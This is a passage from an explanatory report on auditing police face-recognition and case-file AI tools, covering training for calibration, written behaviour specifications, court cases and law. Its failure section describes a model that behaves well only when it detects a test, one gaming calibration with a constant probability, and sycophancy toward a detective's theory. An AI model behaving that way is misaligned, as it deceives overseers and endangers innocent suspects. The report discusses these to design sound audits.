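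Both results matter for police. A detective's theory often comes at the end, after hundreds of pages of documents, so the training pairs must vary where it appears. Detectives also sometimes supply evidence ("I called the bar, and he wasn't there") and not just opinion ("I'm sure it's Cole"). A model that learned to ignore everything the detective types would be useless, and dangerous to an innocent suspect whose alibi the detective had just confirmed.

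A developer could therefore add pairs in which a relevant fact changes and the answer must change too. In synthetic files, the program can calculate how much the answer should change. This is a proposal, and a related attempt had discouraging results. Gupta and colleagues made the training targets for one method depend on whether the hint was right, which mostly weakened the protection against wrong hints. However, their hints contained no evidence that a model could use to tell right hints from wrong ones.

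The developer must also decide which information is irrelevant to each task, because a past conviction should not affect a face comparison but may matter elsewhere in the case.

Consistency training also copies the model's own answer to the neutral version, even if that answer is wrong. It can also increase sycophancy, as it did in some deliberately sycophantic test models in an experiment cited by *Position* (2026).

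### Written behavior specifications

An assistant can mislead a detective even when all its probabilities are right, for example by listing five facts against Cole and mentioning the alarm log in the last line. Developers try to shape this conduct with written specifications. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), this includes their default behavior on honesty and factuality.

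Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It counts "selective emphasis" and technically true but misleading statements as deception, which would cover the buried alarm log. It also treats "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" as dishonest when they are given to placate someone or avoid controversy. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document in training to create synthetic data and rank responses.

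These honesty rules would not settle every police request, because they apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts. A persuasive essay that a user asked for is not a lie under them. Whether Claude should write a one-sided case against Cole depends on the constitution's separate rules on avoiding harm. A police vendor would need a more specific rule, such as "a draft warrant application must include the evidence that points away from the suspect". The vendor could then have a second model grade drafts against that rule and reward the ones that comply.

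Writing a rule down does not ensure that a model follows it. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, each designed to check one part of the *Model Spec*, and had another model grade the responses. In March 2026, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They caution against reading much into the absolute figures, since the test does not weight the rules by importance. The conversations were also simple and everyday, and one with an impatient detective who has a weak case would be a harder test.

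### How the training could fail

A model could become calibrated by outputting the same probability for every file. Suppose the first candidate has a 95% chance of guilt in half of all files and a 19% chance in the other half. A model that always outputs 57% is perfectly calibrated, because 57% is the average, but the detective learns nothing about which leads are strong. The Brier score penalizes this. Always outputting 57% gives an average loss of about 0.245, while outputting 95% and 19% for the corresponding files gives about 0.10.

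Real training can still improve calibration mostly by lowering a model's confidence across the board. Lee and Lee's method cut one model's calibration error on new subjects to 0.16, from 0.50 with the ordinary reward. But the right answer had higher confidence than the wrong one in only about 54% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, so most of the improvement must have come from lower confidence overall. The other two models did better, at 64% and 69%. If a vendor publishes only a calibration error, investigators can't tell whether the model separates good leads from bad ones.

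Calibration on invented cases may also fail to carry over to real ones. Terven and colleagues trained a separate checker to decide which of a model's answers to show, and calibrated it on one collection of trivia questions. On new questions from that collection, the checker let the system answer 31% of the time instead of 20%, while errors among those answers fell from 23% to 14.5%. On a second collection, the system scored worse than it would have by never answering, even though the two sets of trivia questions have much more in common than synthetic and real burglaries do.

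Synthetic files may contain clues to the culprit that real files lack. If the model that writes them tends to give key events too much detail, the model in training may learn to rank highest whoever appears in the most detailed scene. Developers can check for this by testing on files from other models or human writers. They would also need to test on real files in which independent evidence has established who committed the crime.

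The hardest failure to notice is a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. It might learn to give balanced answers for tidy files with invented street names, but still favor the detective's theory when it reads scanned pages with coffee stains and real addresses. The protection that Gupta and colleagues found is a simpler example of good behavior tied to the form of the training data, because it depended on the position of the hint. More training on the same kind of file could make the problem worse by rewarding good behavior only where the model can recognize the test. Developers can make synthetic files harder to recognize by copying the typing errors, duplicates and missing pages of real ones, but a good score on them still would not prove that the model treats a real suspect the same way.

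## How the tool and its users could be audited

Tests of the software alone cannot catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. However good the software is, an examiner can still accept a lookalike, and a detective can still treat a weak lead as proof. An audit therefore has to add people and real casework in stages. The design proposed below combines methods that testers mostly use separately.

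| Layer | What goes in | What auditors measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | Searches and case files with known answers, many of them culprit-absent | False leads, missed culprits, calibration | What people do with the result |
| Paired inputs | Two versions of a case that differ only in something irrelevant | How often the answer changes | Answers that are wrong in both versions |
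| Tool and examiner | Known cases, which working examiners judge on their usual screens | How often an innocent person becomes a lead | How examiners behave when they don't expect a test |
| Live use | Test searches hidden among real ones, and the outcome of every real search | Errors in ordinary work, and what became of each lead | The true culprit in many real cases |

### Testing the software

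To create a culprit-absent face search, auditors take a photo of a known person and remove every picture of that person from the gallery. They then count how often the tool still presents someone as a lead. A tool that always returns 50 faces will fail every time.

The auditors should repeat the searches with galleries of different sizes and with clear, dim and blurred probes. They should report the results separately for each demographic group, because a good average can hide a group for which the tool often fails. They also need searches in which the culprit is present, or a tool that never names anyone would get the best result. Someone should check the apparent errors by hand, since a gallery may list the same person under two names. To test a case-file assistant in an equivalent way, the auditors should give it a file from which they have removed the culprit.

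Suppose the tool produces no false lead in 300 culprit-absent searches. Its true rate of false leads, *p*, could still be above zero. The highest rate that would give 300 clean results at least 5% of the time is

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 1\%.$$

The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of false leads when the culprit is absent is below about 1%. British police run roughly 25,000 face searches a month. If the culprit were absent from half of them, a 1% rate would mean 125 false leads a month.

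The auditors would need about 30,000 clean searches to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Software can run that many quickly, but examiners can't review them all, so tests that involve people will always leave more uncertainty. Dividing the tests between demographic groups adds to the uncertainty. With 50 clean searches for each of six groups, the upper limit for each group is about 6%. The searches must also use different people, because ten photos each of 30 people provide much less information than one photo each of 300.

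Auditors should separately check the tool's calibration by comparing the probabilities it states with how often its predictions prove true.

### Changing one thing at a time

Auditors can test an assistant with the same kinds of pairs a developer could use in training, such as the pharmacy file with and without "I'm sure it's Cole". They could also replace a suspect's name with one more common in another ethnic group. For a face search, they could crop the probe slightly or save it in another format. If a small crop moves a candidate from 30th place to first, the lead is weak.

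Language models can give different answers to identical questions, so the auditors also need to run some unchanged files twice. Suppose the top-ranked suspect changes in 4% of these identical repeats but in 15% of the pairs with a hint. The hint then probably accounts for about 11 percentage points. If most of those changes put Cole first, the assistant is changing its ranking to match the detective's hint.

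As in training, some pairs should include a change that matters, because otherwise a tool that ignored all new information would pass. The auditors should also write their own pairs and keep them secret, since a vendor may have trained the model on published ones. Even then, an assistant that always accuses the former employee would pass every consistency test.

### Testing the tool and examiner together

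Testing the software and the examiners separately and multiplying their error rates can understate how often they err together. Suppose the software produces a false lead in 5% of culprit-absent searches, and examiners accept 8.5% of lookalikes in a separate test. Multiplying gives a combined rate of about 0.4%. But if this software returns lookalikes as close as the hardest ones in the test by Edakoth and colleagues, examiners might accept 21% of them, and the true rate would be about 1.1%. An agency should repeat the joint test whenever it changes its software, because a new algorithm may make errors that are harder to spot.

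Auditors could help measure how far scores sway trained face examiners by randomly assigning them to see the scores either from the start or only after recording a judgement. However, the examiners would know they were being tested and might look more carefully than they do when busy with ordinary casework.

### Hidden tests and real outcomes

A **seeded search** is a test request that the examiner cannot tell from a real one. For example, a volunteer walks through a shop, and an officer sends a still from its security camera to the face search unit with an invented case number. Only some volunteers have a photo in the gallery. A supervisor who knows which requests are tests stops the result before a detective can act on it.

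Hidden tests are practical in forensic work. The fingerprint study described earlier took place in examiners' normal casework, and the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, adds mock cases to its examiners' ordinary work.

If each seeded search took two hours to prepare and check, 300 would take 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. That workload would be reasonable for a national system but not for a small department. Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, so 300 seeded searches would outnumber the real ones by more than 30 to one. Small departments would have to share an audit, perhaps through the state police unit that runs searches for them.

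Seeds should be combined with a record of what happened after every real search. The record should show if the tool returned nobody, the examiner rejected everyone, or a detective cleared the lead. If police charged someone, it should also show how the case ended and what evidence other than the face supported the case. This would show how many leads police had proved wrong, but not the complete error rate, because some cases stay unsolved and some convicted people are innocent.

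Detroit's police record only part of this information, so the public can see how often a face recognition search produced a name but not how often the name was right. A report to the city's police oversight board shows that 60% of 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. In 2025, one search in nine produced a lead. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had no statistics on how often face recognition led to an arrest or conviction. The higher rate in 2020 may be the worse result if many of the possible matches were lookalikes.

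### Adding people who could not have done it

Examiners' mistakes in real casework are hard to count because nobody knows the right answer at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding known-innocent people to candidate lists, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime. If an examiner picks one of these fillers, the choice is certainly wrong.

Suppose an agency adds two fillers to each of 1,000 lists, and examiners pick a filler 30 times. They have picked 1.5% of the 2,000 fillers. If a list also contained eight innocent candidates who looked as much like the culprit as the fillers did, examiners would pick one of those candidates about 12% of the time. Without the fillers, the agency could not see those errors.

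The 12% estimate is too low if the real candidates are closer lookalikes than the fillers. The software should therefore choose as fillers dead people whose similarity scores are close to those of the other candidates.

The idea comes from other forensic comparisons, where an examiner normally receives one sample from the crime and one from the suspect. In *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination*, Quigley-McBride and Wells (2017) described "evidence lineups", in which fillers disguise which sample is the suspect's. An examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed then doesn't know which sample to favor. They published a fuller study in 2018. A face recognition candidate list already contains several possible suspects, so the main benefit of adding fillers to it is that they make errors visible.

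*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) tested the method with fingerprints. In two experiments, 347 undergraduates and 105 forensic science students compared crime-scene prints with the suspect's print, either alone or alongside three fillers. Anyone who picked a filler learned immediately that it was a mistake.

| Participants and method | Matched a guilty suspect | Matched an innocent suspect | Likelihood ratio of a match |
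|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, suspect only | 67.7% | 35.7% | 1.9 |
| Undergraduates, with fillers | 38.5% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Forensic students, suspect only | 66.5% | 29.9% | 2.2 |
| Forensic students, with fillers | 44.9% | 9.7% | 4.6 |

Fillers drew mistaken picks away from innocent suspects, but they also drew many correct picks away from guilty ones. When undergraduates were at least 91% confident that the suspect's print matched, they were right 92.6% of the time with fillers and 75.3% without. The forensic students showed a similar difference, but their group was too small to rule out chance.

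The immediate feedback did not eliminate overconfidence. Undergraduates who used fillers were on average 28 percentage points more confident in their matches than their accuracy justified, compared with less than one point for the others. A programming error gave the two groups slightly different instructions for rating confidence, which may have affected this comparison. The filler group's "no match" answers were also weaker evidence of innocence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 instead of 2.0.

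The experiment also shows that filler picks can give a misleading estimate of the risk to an innocent suspect. When the suspect was innocent, undergraduates picked each filler about 20% of the time on average but the suspect only 13% of the time. An auditor who assumed the two rates were equal would have overestimated that risk. In a face search, the auditor could easily underestimate it instead, because the software returns the closest lookalikes it can find.

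An agency could limit the burden by adding fillers to a random tenth of its searches, or by using them only when a second examiner verifies the result. If an examiner picks a filler, another examiner should review the list from the beginning, because the culprit may still be on it.

Fillers also need protection, since people in a police gallery never agreed to this use of their photos. A record may wrongly list a living person as dead, or a clerk may mistakenly send a filler's name to a detective. The software should hide fillers' names and block lead reports on them. It should not use someone as a filler just because they were in prison at the time, because an error in a release date could put a living person under suspicion. Examiners may recognize dead people as fillers if their photos are old, so the photos would have to match the others in age and style.

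### What to record

Auditors and defense lawyers can check a search only if the agency keeps:

- the original probe and every edited version, with a note of which version produced the result
- the gallery, the software version, the threshold and any other settings
- every search in the case, including those that returned nobody
- the full candidate list, with scores
- for a case-file assistant, each prompt and answer and the documents the software retrieved
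- the examiner's first judgement and any later change
- who received the result, and in what words.

Detroit already has to record some of this. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the city's settlement with Robert Williams and the accompanying police rules. The paperwork for a lead must include the original and edited probe images and list anything, such as poor light, that makes the result less reliable. It must also give the date of the candidate's photo and the number of other photos of that person in the database. In Williams's case, these details would have alerted a reader that a newer license photo existed and had not appeared in the results.

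The rules also require a warning that any result will be false if the culprit has no photo in the database. Officers must attach the lead report to any warrant request for the person it names.

Detroit requires a less detailed audit trail. It must include the user's name and unit, the date, the case number and the reason for the search, but the required entries do not include candidates or scores. The department must keep the trail for at least one year, which is short given that Kimberlee Williams's wrongful arrest took almost five years to become public.

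One drawback of keeping full candidate lists is that they connect thousands of innocent lookalikes with crimes. An agency could encrypt the names and let only auditors and courts unlock them, so that detectives cannot search old lists for new suspects.

### Detroit's review of old cases

The settlement also gave the Detroit police department's Civil Rights Division 180 days to find every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or arrest warrant followed a face recognition lead. For each case, the division had to determine whether police had held a lineup and record any independent evidence. If a case rested only on the lead, or on the lead and a lineup, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

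This is a useful test of whether the case would hold up without the resemblance. But the reviewers worked for the department they were reviewing, and the audit clause does not require them to publish their findings or inform the people arrested. The audit also leaves out leads that never produced an arrest or a warrant, so it can't show how often leads were wrong.

In 2026 the department told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but did not immediately provide a summary of its findings. The department's statement that it has no data on arrests is odd, because the audit had to identify every arrest that followed a lead over more than six years.

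Detroit's face recognition searches fell from about 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, a decrease the police department attributes to the new rules. Police may now use the technology only for serious violent crimes and home invasions, and two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Two commanding officers must also give written approval before an arrest. The figures do not show whether more crimes went unsolved as a result of the decrease.

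A weak case could still get through because the form on which officers list their further evidence has a box for "Witness Statements". Officers could tick it for a witness who picked out the suspect's face, which would not be independent evidence as a sighting of his car would be. An auditor should therefore read the statement instead of counting the tick.

### What the defense receives

Defense lawyers have the strongest reason to look for errors, but they often don't receive the records. In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey addressed this problem in an armed robbery case. A New Jersey police center searched for a match to a still of the robber, found none and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police, whose search led to Francisco Arteaga. The employee the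 robber had struck picked Arteaga from a photo lineup, and so did a manager who had not been present during the robbery but thought she recognized the robber from earlier that day.

Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items, including the edited probes, the candidate list with scores, the error rates, the source code and the analyst's training. Prosecutors provided two, including the first ten candidates for each probe. The trial judge refused to order the rest, reasoning that the lineup picks, not the software, had justified the arrest.

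The appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that if the software had found the wrong man, the lineup would not have contained the robber. Details of the search could also show that police had overlooked another suspect. The court still allowed prosecutors to use the lineup picks because it examined only how police had run the lineup and considered the reason for including Arteaga irrelevant to that.

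The ruling did little for Arteaga. New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. Arteaga, who denied the robbery, had by then spent nearly four years in jail, and he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children. The head of the public defender's forensic unit said prosecutors were not complying with the ruling in other cases either.

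In June 2026 the state's highest court narrowed the rule in *State v. Tybear Miles*, a murder case. Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the 13 items are not an automatic checklist. Prosecutors in the case must identify the tools and explain how police used them, and the court expects this to be the minimum in most cases. Defendants must show a particular need to obtain source code or other trade secrets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the ruling as building on the earlier decision, but the ruling also reduced what defendants can expect.

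Miles's case is a good argument for keeping records. Police searched for an Instagram photo of a man an informant had recognized on video, and an officer reported "a positive match" for Miles. In one of two searches, Miles ranked eighth on a list of ten. The state police then said they had no record of any request in the case, so it was unclear where the results had come from.

The limit on access to source code may matter less than it seems. A neural network's behavior depends mostly on millions of numbers learned in training, so reading the program reveals little about its errors. A defense expert would learn more by repeating the search with the same settings, then searching with similar probes of people who are not in the gallery.

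These decisions bind only New Jersey, and *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) raises the question of what happens to people elsewhere. In 2018, a Florida appeals court upheld Willie Lynch's conviction even though his lawyers had never received the photos of the other candidates.

### What the law requires

US rules come mainly from states, cities and courts. BridgeDetroit counts at least 15 states that restrict or regulate police use of face recognition, and Indiana's lineup rule is one example. The Constitution requires all prosecutors to disclose evidence that favors the defendant, but courts disagree about whether this includes the details of a face recognition search.

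The European Union's AI Act classifies software that identifies people from recorded images as high-risk. Such software must log each search, and its users must be made aware of automation bias. Two trained people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate for police under EU or national law. Police must document every search in the case file and report their use of the technology each year. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the software's result.

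The word "solely" leaves the same gap as in many American policies, since a lineup might satisfy it. The Act also requires police to request authorization from a court or similar authority for some searches, but it exempts the initial identification of a possible suspect based on facts directly linked to the crime. Police most often use suspect-ranking tools for this kind of identification. The Act may also cover some case-file assistants, since its high-risk list includes software that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence.

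These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems of this kind, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

British police work mostly under general laws on data protection, equality and human rights, and in December 2025 the government began consulting on a dedicated legal framework. Existing law can require a kind of audit. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not properly checked whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. British prosecutors must also disclose material that could undermine their case, but they can do so only if police have kept it.

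### Who would pay for an audit and publish it

Police departments have little reason to pay for an audit that could embarrass them or help people sue them. Even basic figures can be hard to obtain. When BridgeDetroit asked the Michigan State Police how many searches Detroit had requested, the police quoted it $1,000 for the records. New Jersey's attorney general does not track how many agencies in the state use face recognition, according to New Jersey Monitor. Some vendors also make customers sign non-disclosure agreements.

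Some parts of an audit are cheap. Software can save settings and candidate lists automatically, and a city can refuse to buy a product that doesn't. A state could make access to its gallery depend on reporting outcomes, which would also solve the problem of small departments that run too few searches to evaluate individually. Seeded searches and tests with examiners cost more, so it makes sense to start them at the agencies that run the most searches.

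Outside enforcement would help too. Detroit's settlement lets a federal court enforce its terms for four years, during which the city may not weaken the new protections. A similar agreement could require an outside auditor and a published summary that omits suspects' names.

Everyone involved should also agree before the audit on what will happen if the result is bad. Without such an agreement, complaints about lost leads can undo a reform, as they did with the higher match threshold in Britain. If a contract stated the rate of false leads at which searches would be suspended, a bad result would be harder to ignore.
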